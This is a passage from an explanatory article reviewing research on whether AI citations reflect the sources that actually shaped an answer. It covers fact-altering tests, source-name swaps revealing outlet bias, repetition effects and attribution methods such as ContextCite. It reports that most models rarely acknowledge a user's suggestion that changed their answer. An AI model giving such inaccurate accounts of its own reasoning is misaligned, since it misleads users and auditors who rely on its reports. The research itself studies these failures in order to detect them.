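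The rates depend on how the researchers make the change. At first, Abbas and colleagues altered the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rates were also higher for larger changes. When the false date was two to five years off, the rate was 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, but it rose to 16.3% and 17.6% when the date was more than a century off. Some of what the test counts as ignoring a source is therefore a sensible refusal to believe it. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave an even better response by reporting the false number and adding that the source looked wrong.

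These percentages measure something different from the planted-words test. Planting words shows whether a model will cite a passage that gives no real support, while changing a fact shows whether the answer depended on the passages at all. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Models relied on memory more when they already knew the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 claims, and 13.2% of these came from memory in the main test, compared with 2.9% of the 205 claims for which it couldn't. Larger models can answer more questions from memory, and within the Qwen family the share of claims that came from memory generally rose with size. The largest model in the study had only 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the trend continues in today's leading models.

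### Asking the model what it used

These tests require running a model again with altered documents, which ordinary readers can't easily do. It would be simpler if the model could report what had influenced it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used quiz questions that included a user's suggested answer to test whether models can do this. The model had to end its reply by naming anything it relied on, or writing "none". The researchers also asked the same question four more times without the suggestion to see whether it had made a difference.

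Nine of the eleven leading models tested named a suggestion as an influence in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of those cases, but also in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. It was therefore right 55% of the time when the suggestion had changed its answer and 77% of the time when it hadn't, an average of 66%. No model averaged higher, and guessing would average 50%.

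Direct training worked much better than rewarding correct answers had in Khan and Bhuyan's comparison. Zhou and colleagues trained four small open models on their own replies, changing only the last line to state the true influence. The average for Qwen3-8B rose from 49% to 86%. The improvement was smaller, from 64% to 75%, on prompts containing two pieces of information that supported different answers, which is the closest any of these studies came to a contested question. The two pieces were short statements, such as a user's suggestion and a tool's output, and each pointed to a single answer, so they were much simpler than two articles about phone bans.

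### Inside a model as it cites

van Dort and Heuss tried to find out what triggers a citation by comparing two runs of Llama-3.1-8B. In both, the question is "What is the capital of Uganda?" In one run the model has a document that reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and it cites the document. In the other it has a similar sentence about something else, and it answers without a citation.

As a model reads, each of its layers produces a set of numbers for every word, called activations. Van Dort and Heuss copied activations from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. The score for each location is:

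score = (preference after copying − preference without a citation) / (preference with a citation − preference without one)

Suppose the preference is 4 in the run with the right document and −2 in the other. If copying one activation into the second run raises the preference to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the copied activation restores half of the difference.

The word "Uganda" in the question was an important location. Although the question is the same in both runs, copying the activation at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss propose that an early layer marks "Uganda" in the document and the model passes this mark to the same name in the question, where later layers combine it with other signals. If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there, they expected the answer itself, "Kampala",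 to matter most, but it wasn't among the main influences on the citation.

Matching names would also explain why adding the words "Heath Ledger" to a cartoon summary could lead the model to cite it. Van Dort and Heuss also strengthened the parts of the model that promote citing, which restored more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out and had very little effect on whether its answers were correct. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes. But they didn't trace how the model produced the answer. It might have taken "Kampala" from the document and then cited the document because the names matched, in which case the citation would be faithful even though the reason for adding it was shallow.

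The main experiment used one small model, one document at a time and simple facts. The same parts of the model also affected citations when questions needed several documents. But this is weak evidence of how models handle such questions well, because Llama cited exactly the right documents in 0.1% of those cases before those parts were strengthened and in about 2% afterwards.

The mechanism may well differ in other models. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) studied two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, as they wrote reports from up to 15 documents. In the smaller model, citations tended to be correct when the parts that read the documents and the parts that recall trained-in knowledge pushed in the same direction. In the larger one, citations tended to be correct when the two contributed different information. In both, strong recall was associated with correct citations,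 perhaps because the model was confirming what it had read. The study tested whether sources supported the text, not whether they caused it, but its results are a reason not to treat every use of memory as a sign of a bad citation.

### What this means for contested questions

None of these experiments used contested questions. If models match words on such questions too, they could misattribute claims without anyone planting anything, because people who argue against a view usually repeat it first. A page opposing phone bans may well contain the sentence "Supporters claim that exam results rise after a ban." A model that took this claim from a favourable page could cite the opposing page instead. If an answer cited three pages for a ban and one against, replacing one favourable page would make the citations look balanced, at two each, even though the text was as one-sided as before.

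Trained-in knowledge could also matter more. Models are trained on many arguments about familiar controversies, and Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory over four times as often when it already had an answer. But the comparison is loose, since a date is a single fact, while an opinion about phone bans could draw on thousands of documents. Trained-in knowledge might matter less for new studies, which can't have been in the training data.

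A researcher could still run the changed-fact test by reversing the finding on every retrieved page. But if the model only hedged, the result would be hard to interpret. If its training data included other studies, it would be reasonable for the model to hedge when every page reports the same finding, just as it was reasonable for Qwen2.5-14B to doubt some of the altered dates.

A fully faithful citation can still hide the influence of training, because a model's expectations affect which pages it finds. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the search queries of several AI agents on difficult factual questions. More than half of the queries started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved material. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it less than a third of the time.

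The agents still took account of what they found. Without search tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When it could search a collection from which the researchers had removed all the supporting documents, its score fell to 8.0%. The search results evidently changed its answers, even though its own guesses had shaped many of the searches.

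On the smartphone question, a model that starts from the assumption that bans work might search for "phone ban improves exam results", find a page reporting an improvement and base its sentence on that page. The citation would meet all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions. But the assumption behind the search would not appear in the answer, and changing the page's findings wouldn't reveal it. To detect it, a researcher would need to see the search queries or have the model search again from a different assumption.

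Sentences about contested questions may also have several causes. For example, "Most evidence favours a ban" could depend on three pages and the model's training, with no single page being essential. The definition of faithfulness requires a cited page to have affected the sentence, but doesn't specify how much. A page that slightly strengthened the wording and a page that reversed the conclusion would both qualify, and the reader would see the same kind of link for each.

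## Does the name of a source change the weight of what it says?

A page can influence an answer through its text or through the name attached to it. For example, a model may give more weight to a claim that exam results rose after phone bans if it comes from a national newspaper than if the same words come from a parents' blog. That would be a source preference, a tendency to favour information because of the name on it. Readers can see the source's name in a citation, but not how much that name affected the weight the model gave the claim.

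### How a source swap works

One forerunner of today's experiments left names out. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagree on yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for each answer, told it to rely on these alone, and noted which paragraph its reply matched. A paragraph's **win rate** is the share of such contests that it wins:

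win rate = contests in which the model gives the paragraph's answer / all of the paragraph's contests

If a paragraph is compared with five opposing paragraphs, once in each order, and wins seven of the ten comparisons, its win rate is 70%. Most of the models, which included LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, favoured paragraphs that closely matched the question. Adding a line that stated the text's topic helped a paragraph win, but adding scientific references did not.

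In a source swap, the researcher shows a model two articles labelled with source names and records its choice, then repeats the test with the labels exchanged, without changing either article. The researcher also has to run each version with the articles in both orders. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models gave prominence to the earlier parts of their input in about 10% of cases. If one newspaper's article always came first, this tendency would look like a preference for that newspaper.

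Suppose a model has to choose between an article that supports phone bans and one that opposes them. At first, the supporting article is attributed to the *Herald* and the opposing one to the *Courier*, both invented sources. The table shows how often three imaginary models choose the supporting article.

| What the model goes by | Original labels | Labels exchanged | Pull of the text | Pull of the name |
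|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 80% | 80% | 30 | 0 |
| The name alone | 80% | 20% | 0 | 30 |
| Both | 80% | 60% | 20 | 10 |

The last two columns, in percentage points, come from the first two:

pull of the text = (original + exchanged) / 2 − 50

pull of the name = (original − exchanged) / 2

The three models behave identically with the original labels, so counting citations under those labels can't tell them apart. The arithmetic assumes that the two effects add together. The researcher can check this by repeating the test without labels. If the assumption holds, the third model should choose the favourable article 70% of the time.

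### Choosing between articles

Khan and colleagues applied the method to twelve models, the newest being GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano from April 2025. ChatGPT generated 25 pairs of news articles, and the two articles in each pair differed only in wording. Each model played an experienced editor and chose the article with the higher journalistic standards. The researchers varied the names above the articles among 60 American and British outlets.

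An outlet's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If names made no difference, every outlet would win about half. Khan and colleagues measured the strength of a model's preferences by the standard deviation of these percentages, or how widely they spread around the average. It is 0 if all outlets win equally often and about 29 if the model follows a strict ranking of the 60 outlets regardless of the articles' content. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21 and GPT-4.1 Mini 18, so their choices depended heavily on the names. The smallest Llama model scored 11, and a DeepSeek model built on Llama scored 4. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the outlets in a similar order.

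The next experiment used real articles from AllSides, a website that shows coverage of the same event from the left, the centre and the right. For each event, the model chose one of three articles. The paper's main text gives the total as 3,855 events, but its appendix gives it as 3,855 articles, which would mean 1,285 events. The model saw the articles without source names, with the correct names, and with names swapped between two of the three political groups.

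Most of the larger models chose differently when they could see the outlets' names, and their choices changed again when the names were swapped. They chose right-leaning articles much more often when the articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The names don't explain the whole pattern, because the models already chose fewer right-leaning articles without them. Smaller models from the same families divided their choices more evenly.

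The instructions may have encouraged these results by asking for the article that "best adheres to journalistic standards", since an outlet's reputation is relevant to that. A model asked to pick the article with the clearest account of a disagreement might rely less on the outlet's name. Whether a model should use the name at all is a separate question.

It isn't clear how the models acquired these preferences. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for documents that contain both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the rankings. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often but ranked high. Later training must play some part, since the DeepSeek model and Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B have the same base model but quite different preferences.

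A name also has to be recognisable to have an effect. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the outlet's full name. With its X handle, @apfactcheck, this fell to 53%, close to chance. Khan and colleagues point out that, conversely, a site that imitates a trusted name might gain some of its advantage.

### Choosing which page to cite

AI search systems rarely have to pick an article for publication. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested a task closer to their usual work, answering a question and citing a source. They wrote 1,340 questions about news events from 2024 and paired each with a passage from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, again using AllSides. Five models answered from the two passages. To measure the lean of their citations, Dai and colleagues used this index:

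citation preference index = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100

The index is positive if a model cites the left-leaning passage more often than the right-leaning one. GPT-4o scored 9.2, which means about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning passage and 45 to the right-leaning one. The table gives the index with the real names, with no names and with the names swapped. The pulls are calculated from the real-name and swapped-name scores, as in the invented example, but without subtracting 50, because a neutral model scores 0.

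| Model | Real names | No names | Exchanged names | Pull of the text | Pull of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

For every model, the index without names is within one point of the calculated pull of the text, so adding the pulls of name and text works well here. The name mattered more than the text for Llama and both Qwen models, and perhaps slightly more for GPT-4o mini. The text mattered more for GPT-4o, so the paper's title doesn't fit the largest commercial model tested. GPT-4o still cited left-leaning passages more often when they carried the names of right-leaning outlets.

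The text's effect could reflect its politics or just its usefulness. Differences in relevance probably explain little of the effect, since human raters judged the two passages equally relevant for 47 of 50 sampled questions. The models were also poor at recognising a passage's politics. GPT-4o told left from right in only 64% of cases from the text alone, where guessing would achieve 50%, but in 99.8% of cases from the outlet's name alone.

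Dai and colleagues also ran the passages through six standard retrieval methods, which rank documents by how well they match a question. With the real names, the index ranged from −2.8 to 1.6, and removing or swapping the names barely changed it, so in this experiment the lean appeared when the language models chose what to cite. The retrieval methods are much simpler than a commercial search engine such as Google, whose results leaned left in the audits.

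The slant of the question had a larger effect than the names. Dai and colleagues wrote more questions, each based on only one of the two passages, so the wording favoured one side. GPT-4o's index was 24 for questions from the left-leaning passage and −7 for those from the right-leaning one, a difference of 31 points. Swapping the names on neutral questions had changed the index by about 6 points.

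Dai and colleagues conclude that outlet names had the same effect on slanted questions as on neutral ones, but their figures for right-leaning questions don't fully support this. When they swapped the names, Llama's index rose from −18 to −11 and GPT-4o mini's from −13 to −10. This means these two models had cited sources more often when they carried right-leaning names, the opposite of what happened with neutral questions. The models may have been matching outlets to the slant of the question instead of always favoring left-leaning ones.

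The models also had to cite exactly one passage, even if both supported the answer. In one example, CNN Business and Fox Business both report that the American economy added 216,000 jobs in December and that unemployment was 3.7%, so the answer would be the same whichever passage the model cited. Swapping the outlets' names can therefore change which outlet gets the credit, and the readers who follow the link, without changing the answer.

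### Telling a model to ignore the name

Khan and colleagues tried to reduce source bias by telling models not to be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and to focus on how well-rounded and well-evidenced each article was. The instruction made little difference, and some models chose left-leaning and centrist articles even more often.

Dai and colleagues tried two instructions. One asked the model for an answer and citations "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes", and the other also told it to analyse the political bias of each passage first. In nearly every case, the citations leaned further left than before. Asking a model to think about bias may draw its attention to the outlet's name, which is a much better clue to a passage's politics than the text is.

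Instructions worked better when they gave the model something to look for. In another of Khan and colleagues' experiments, models chose among sellers of the same product on Amazon. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 48% of the time with no particular instruction and 70% when told to prioritise price. The model can compare the listed prices, but it has no comparable way to check that it has disregarded a name.

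A longer prompt can do more to reduce this bias. In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) asked models to label articles as left, centre or right, first without a source and then under the names of nine outlets. All six of the main models, including GPT-4.1, tended to shift their labels towards the outlet's known politics. Invented names, such as "Millennial Times", had a similar effect. Park and Kim then had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite the instructions, showing it how much bias remained after each attempt. The final prompt grew from 550 to 2,969 characters and led the model through the evidence in the article before asking for a label.

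Park and Kim scored the results on two measures, each from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is how far verdicts move when an outlet's name appears, and coherence is how often the movement fits the outlet's politics.

| Model | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Coherence before | Coherence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.439 | 0.385 | 0.605 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.479 | 0.178 | 0.540 | 0.480 |

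Park and Kim write that Qwen became insensitive to names, but its sensitivity fell by only an eighth. Names still moved its verdicts, though no longer in the expected direction. Gemma's improvement is more convincing because its verdicts moved much less, even though the prompt had been developed on Qwen. Park and Kim tested the prompt only on labelling articles, so it might not help when a model is choosing what to cite.

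### Stated and revealed preferences

Khan and colleagues also used the quicker method of asking the models directly which sources they trust. They showed the models pairs of names without articles and asked them to rank the two. The table compares the spread of these stated preferences with that of revealed preferences, which come from the models' choices between articles or products.

| Model | News outlets, stated | News outlets, revealed | Online shops, stated | Online shops, revealed |
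|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

When asked directly, all four models ranked news outlets almost as strictly as possible. Their choices between articles followed the outlets' names less closely, which is partly to be expected because the articles also differed in wording. Differences in wording can't explain the results for shops, where both listings had the same description and price. Ministral-8B stated strong preferences between shops, but these had almost no effect on which product it chose.

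A model can have a spread near zero without being impartial. A model that always picked the first product, for example, would score 0 because every shop comes first half the time. In a different experiment, Schuster and colleagues found that models with a stronger tendency to choose by position showed weaker source preferences. So if swapping the names has no effect, the model may have barely compared the texts.

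A model's stated preference between sources can also be the opposite of its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues compared how 13 open models rated the credibility of different kinds of source with how they chose between conflicting facts. Testing each model on 15 pairs of source types gave 195 comparisons. In 139 of these, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but significantly stronger. In 38, the two were in opposite directions. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B rated older people as more credible than younger ones, but chose the younger person's version when the two gave conflicting facts.

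Wan and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024. They asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was from 1 to 5, and the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models' answers agreed with. An auditor who asks a model for its favourite newspapers therefore learns little about how it will treat them in an answer.

### Kinds of source and kinds of author

A model's preference for a well-known outlet is hard to interpret. It may favour Reuters because it is a news agency, because it is famous or because of particular articles in its training data. Schuster and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the sources as well as the facts. They used newspapers and government agencies in fictional towns, private individuals with common names and social media accounts with random usernames. They presented two tables, each under a source's name, that differed in one detail, such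 as a date of birth.

They measured preference by the change in the probability that the model gave to an answer:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

If a model chooses answer A over answer B with a probability of 55% when neither has a source, and 70% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, its preference for the agency over the user is 15 points. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference for the answer itself.

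Besides the general preference for institutions, all 13 models preferred a claim with any named source to a similar claim with none. They favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender and academic title made only a small difference.

Personal details may matter more when a model judges opinions. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and public health topics. Each model assessed every statement ten times, for a total of 192,000 assessments. The models were versions of Grok, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI's o3-mini. According to the University of Zurich's *New Publication*, they generally agreed with one another when they weren't told who had written a statement.

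Naming an author changed the models' judgements. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* reports that even the author's nationality could do this, and that most models agreed slightly less with a text if they believed another AI had written it. These results don't contradict Schuster's, because rating agreement with a statement is quite different from choosing between two dates of birth. But answering a contested question is usually more like rating agreement. A model might, for instance, discount an argument about phone bans because of its author's nationality, and a link to the article would look the same whether or not it had done so.

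### When repetition outweighs the name

Schuster and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of repetition from that of a real majority. They set a government agency, the source the models trusted most, against social media users, and presented the users' version in three ways. The table shows the average change in the models' preferences for each, compared with when each side's version appeared once.

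| How the social media claim appears | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One copy of the table, with both users named above it | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, all the models switched to the social media version. A second copy from the same user had nearly the same effect as a copy from a second user, although only the second user's agreement adds at least some evidence. When a single copy was attributed to two users, the models stayed with the government's version. They responded to the amount of text and hardly at all to the number of users who supported it.

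This could matter a great deal on the web, where many sites republish the same agency story or press release. In the invented phone-ban example, ten of the pages opposing the ban are copies of a phone maker's press release. A model that reads several of them may give the company's claims more weight than a government study that appears once. It might then cite a few of the copies under different names, and a reader would reasonably take them for independent sources. However, Schuster and colleagues tested only exact repeats in short tables, and real copies usually differ a little in wording.

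Telling models that simple repetition should not influence their choice reduced the effect, but usually didn't restore the original order of preference. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to answer prompts with a repeated table more like it had originally answered them without the repetition. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, and the tests used government agencies and social media users, so the model couldn't succeed just by remembering particular kinds of source.

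The training worked fairly well when combined with an instruction to consider credibility. Repeating an unsourced claim had moved the model 45.9 points away from a government agency's version before the training, but only 9.6 points afterward, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the competing version came from social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

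The remedy does harm if it makes a model discount genuine agreement too. Three independent studies that find the same effect of phone bans are better evidence than one, even if their summaries read alike. After the training, Gemma treated two users with separate tables more like two users who shared one, and the models had already given very little weight to a shared table. A better remedy would first identify which pages depend on one another. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have been enough in their simple test but would be much harder with real documents.

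### From choosing a source to writing an answer

Nearly all these experiments force a model to choose one article, one citation or one fact. An answer about phone bans can use both sides, so the model may not have to choose between a famous source and a lesser-known one. A preference for famous names might then disappear, or it might still affect which side comes first, how much space each side gets or how many doubts the answer raises about each.

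Schuster and colleagues tested part of this objection by letting the models reply that the question couldn't be answered. Most models rarely did, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the kinds of source in the same order. But four of the larger models, three Qwen models and Llama-3.1-70B, gave this reply a probability of 30% to 59%. Forced choices may exaggerate the effect of source names on models like these, which might report both claims if they could.

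Park and Kim tested a task closer to ordinary writing, in which five models summarised news articles attributed to different outlets. They used software to find the people and organisations in each summary and classify whether it described them positively, negatively or neutrally. Naming an outlet changed Mistral-Small's summaries most. Compared with its summaries of the same articles without a name, its share of positive descriptions changed by 8 percentage points on average, negative ones by 16 and neutral ones by 18. In the other four models, the shares of negative and neutral descriptions each changed by at least about 12 points.

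Some of this variation would probably occur even if the name stayed the same, because the models' output was slightly random. The averages also don't measure direction, so they don't show that a summary moved towards the outlet's politics. Ratings of political stance from a separate program did show such a shift for Gemma-2-27B, but not for every model. Five people also compared summaries of ten articles, and four of them noticed a change in political stance more than half the time. These results suggest that a name can change how a model describes an article's contents, though they don't establish by how much.

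In this experiment, Llama-3.3-70B unexpectedly added a note to a summary that the article's stance didn't match the outlet named above it. This could be a problem whenever real left- and right-leaning outlets are swapped, because some articles will be very unlikely to have come from the outlet named. If a model detects the mismatch, its response may be due to that and not to the outlet. Using invented outlets, or articles that either newspaper could plausibly have published, would reduce the risk.

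None of the models in these swaps is from 2026, so the results may not carry over to current systems. But there is little reason to assume that progress has removed the effect, since Khan and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, and Park and Kim all found that larger models tended to show stronger source preferences than smaller ones of the same family. Swapping the publishers' names in Hagar's fixed search results would show whether the names or the articles caused the left lean in current models' citations.

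The articles would have to be recent. Dai and colleagues chose news from 2024 because it was unlikely to be in the models' training data, but a model released in 2026 may well have been trained on those articles with their real sources named. Khan and colleagues published the software they used to collect their articles, so others can repeat the test with the latest headlines.

A test that swaps source names could use full answers and measure the balance of statements instead of a single choice. Suppose a model reads several pages on phone bans and writes an answer with eight statements in favour and two against, a balance of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The researcher then swaps the names between the two sides, and the new answer has six in favour and four against, a balance of 0.2. The effect of the text is the average, 0.4, and the effect of the name is half the difference, 0.2. Each version would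 need many runs because a model can write different answers to the same prompt. If both answers cited every page once, they would link to the same outlets, so counting citations would not show the change.

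## Measuring a source's influence by removing it

A source swap isolates the effect of a name by keeping the text fixed. To estimate how much weight a model gives a whole page, a researcher can run a removal test, deleting the page and measuring how the answer changes.

### How the test works

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word. In their version of the test, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, keep the model's original answer, take away a source, and calculate how likely the model would now be to write the same words:

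influence of a source = probability of the original answer with every source − its probability without that source

A positive score means that the source made the answer more likely, and a negative score means that it made the answer less likely.

The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it is usually tiny. If a model gives each word of a 20-word sentence a probability of 0.9, the sentence has a probability of about 0.12. If removing a page lowers each word's probability to 0.8, the sentence's probability falls to about 0.01. Researchers therefore usually compare the logarithms of the probabilities, which turn the product into a sum. In this example, the logarithm falls by 20 × ln(0.9/0.8), or about 2.4.

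The test can also measure a source's influence on a single sentence, by holding the text before it fixed. This can miss indirect influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the birth year, which stays in the text, so deleting the source of the birth date may hardly affect the second sentence. Similarly, once an answer has opened with "Phone bans work", it may be likely to continue in favour of bans whichever pages remain.

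The score also doesn't show the direction of a page's influence, which matters for studying bias. If removing a page makes the original answer less likely, the answer depended on that page, but the new answer could be more favourable to a ban or less. A yes-or-no question avoids this problem, because a fall in the probability of "yes" is a rise in the probability of "no".

### When two pages make the same case

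Suppose a model is asked whether schools should ban smartphones and is given three pages as sources. Pages A and B make the same argument for a ban, and page C argues against one.

| Pages the model reads | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.85 |
| A and B | 0.87 |
| C alone | 0.25 |
| C with either A or B | 0.70 |
| A, B and C | 0.72 |

Removing one page at a time from the full set gives these scores:

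A: 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02

B: 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02

C: 0.72 − 0.87 = −0.15

Removing one page at a time understates the influence of A and B, the two pages that support "yes", because when either is removed, the other still supports that answer. Removing both lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.72 to 0.25, a drop of 0.47. Yet their individual scores make them seem almost irrelevant and make C appear to be by far the most influential page. The three scores also add up to −0.11, although the pages together raised the probability of "yes" by 0.22.

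The Shapley value, originally a way to divide a team's winnings among its members, deals with this by using every order in which the pages could be added. A page's score is the average change in the probability, across all orders, when that page joins the ones already there.

| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| A, C, B | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
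| B, A, C | 0.02 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| B, C, A | 0.02 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| C, A, B | 0.45 | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| C, B, A | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| Total | 1.21 | 1.21 | −1.10 |
| Average (total / 6) | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.18 |

A and B each get the same credit when added before the other. The averages are Shapley values, so they add up to the full change from no pages to three, which is 0.22.

These values still depend on what counts as one source. If B didn't exist, A's value would be 0.40, so adding B, a copy of A, halves the credit A receives for the same argument. If the researcher treats A and B as a single source, the pair scores 0.42 and C scores −0.20. An auditor who wants to know how much weight a side received should therefore add up the scores of its pages, or group the pages before scoring them.

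Duplication has a large effect on removal tests in practice. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four models pages from long documents, such as financial reports, and covered the place a benchmark listed as the answer's location. When the same fact also appeared elsewhere in the input, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When the researchers covered every known copy, only 20% to 53% stayed correct.

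For GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the four, survival fell from 94% to 53%. A test that covered only the benchmark's location would have wrongly suggested that 41% of its correct answers didn't depend on the fact. Each model's result comes from only 25 to 32 answers. Some answers survived even the full test because the figure was still visible in a chart or logo.

Yuan and colleagues also had a model look for the copies and covered them as a set. This closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering all known copies, though the search missed many copies across the documents. Finding duplicates is probably harder for contested questions, where two pages can make the same argument without sharing a number or a phrase. Even if the search found every copy, a researcher couldn't tell which one the model read. In the invented example, the researcher can establish that the answer depends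 on the case A and B share, but not that the model took it from A.

### Getting by with fewer runs

Three pages have eight possible combinations, ten have 1,024, and fifteen have 32,768, so *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes Shapley values as feasible only for small numbers of documents.

Sampling only some of the orders takes fewer runs but is imprecise. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) ranked 15 worked examples in a prompt by their influence. Sampling 20 random orders took 301 runs for each answer, and the rankings from two separate sets of ten orders had a correlation of only 0.73.

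**ContextCite** replaces the exact calculation with an estimate. It usually treats each sentence in the material as a source and works as follows:

1. Remove sentences at random, each with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate the probability *p* that the model would still write the original answer, and convert it to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
3. Repeat with other random removals.
4. Find a weight for each sentence so that adding up the weights of the sentences that remain, plus a constant, predicts the log-odds. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.

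The weights are the influence scores. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from 98 sentences. ContextCite needed 32 runs, fewer than the 98 needed to remove each sentence once, and found that two sentences were mainly responsible. This can be enough because the number of runs required grows roughly in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, and only slowly with the total. ContextCite may therefore suit questions about the weather better than contested ones, where one sentence of the answer could depend on dozens of source sentences.

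Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite mainly on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of several collections of questions and news articles. They deleted the sentences that each attribution method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing sentences one at a time and measuring each sentence's similarity to the answer.

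The researchers also tested ContextCite on answers hijacked by instructions they had hidden in the material, so they knew in advance which text was responsible. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the type of attack.

The method assumes that the effects of different sentences add together, and its developers expect this assumption to fail when many sources contain the same information. For the three invented pages, a simple version of the fit, using plain probabilities from all eight combinations and no penalty, gives weights of 0.21 each for A and B and −0.175 for C. These weights are close to the Shapley values, so they divide the credit sensibly. But they predict that removing A from the full set would lower the probability of "yes" by 0.21, when it would really fall by 0.02.

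Yuan and colleagues saw the same division of credit in real documents when they ran ContextCite on a small model. A passage with copies elsewhere scored about a third as high as one without copies, while all the copies together scored about as high as one unique passage. A user can check whether the assumption holds by setting aside a few removals and comparing their predicted effects with the real ones.

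*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that avoids running new removals for every answer. As a model writes, components called **attention heads** assign weights to the earlier words, and some heads track the relevant material much better than others. Averaging the weights of all the heads had given poor results on some models. AT2 instead learns from removals how much to rely on each head, then applies that formula to new answers.

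Training AT2 takes 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of removals about as well as a ContextCite-style fit that used many runs for each answer. It performed similarly whether it was trained on the same kind of task or on a general collection. Because AT2 is trained to predict the effects of removals, it probably has the same difficulties with duplicates.

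Neither method guarantees how accurate its scores will be. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved such a guarantee in November 2026. Instead of deleting a source outright, their method gradually reduces the attention the model pays to it. It combines the exact rate at which the answer's probability begins to change with random samples of how that rate itself changes. If the permitted error is *ε*, the number of runs needed to estimate the effect of every single removal is at most proportional to:

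√ln(1/*ε*) / *ε*

The number of sources doesn't appear in this formula, so adding a thousand sentences doesn't change the bound. Halving the permitted error from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by about 2.2. They also proved that no method using the same kind of information about the model can do substantially better.

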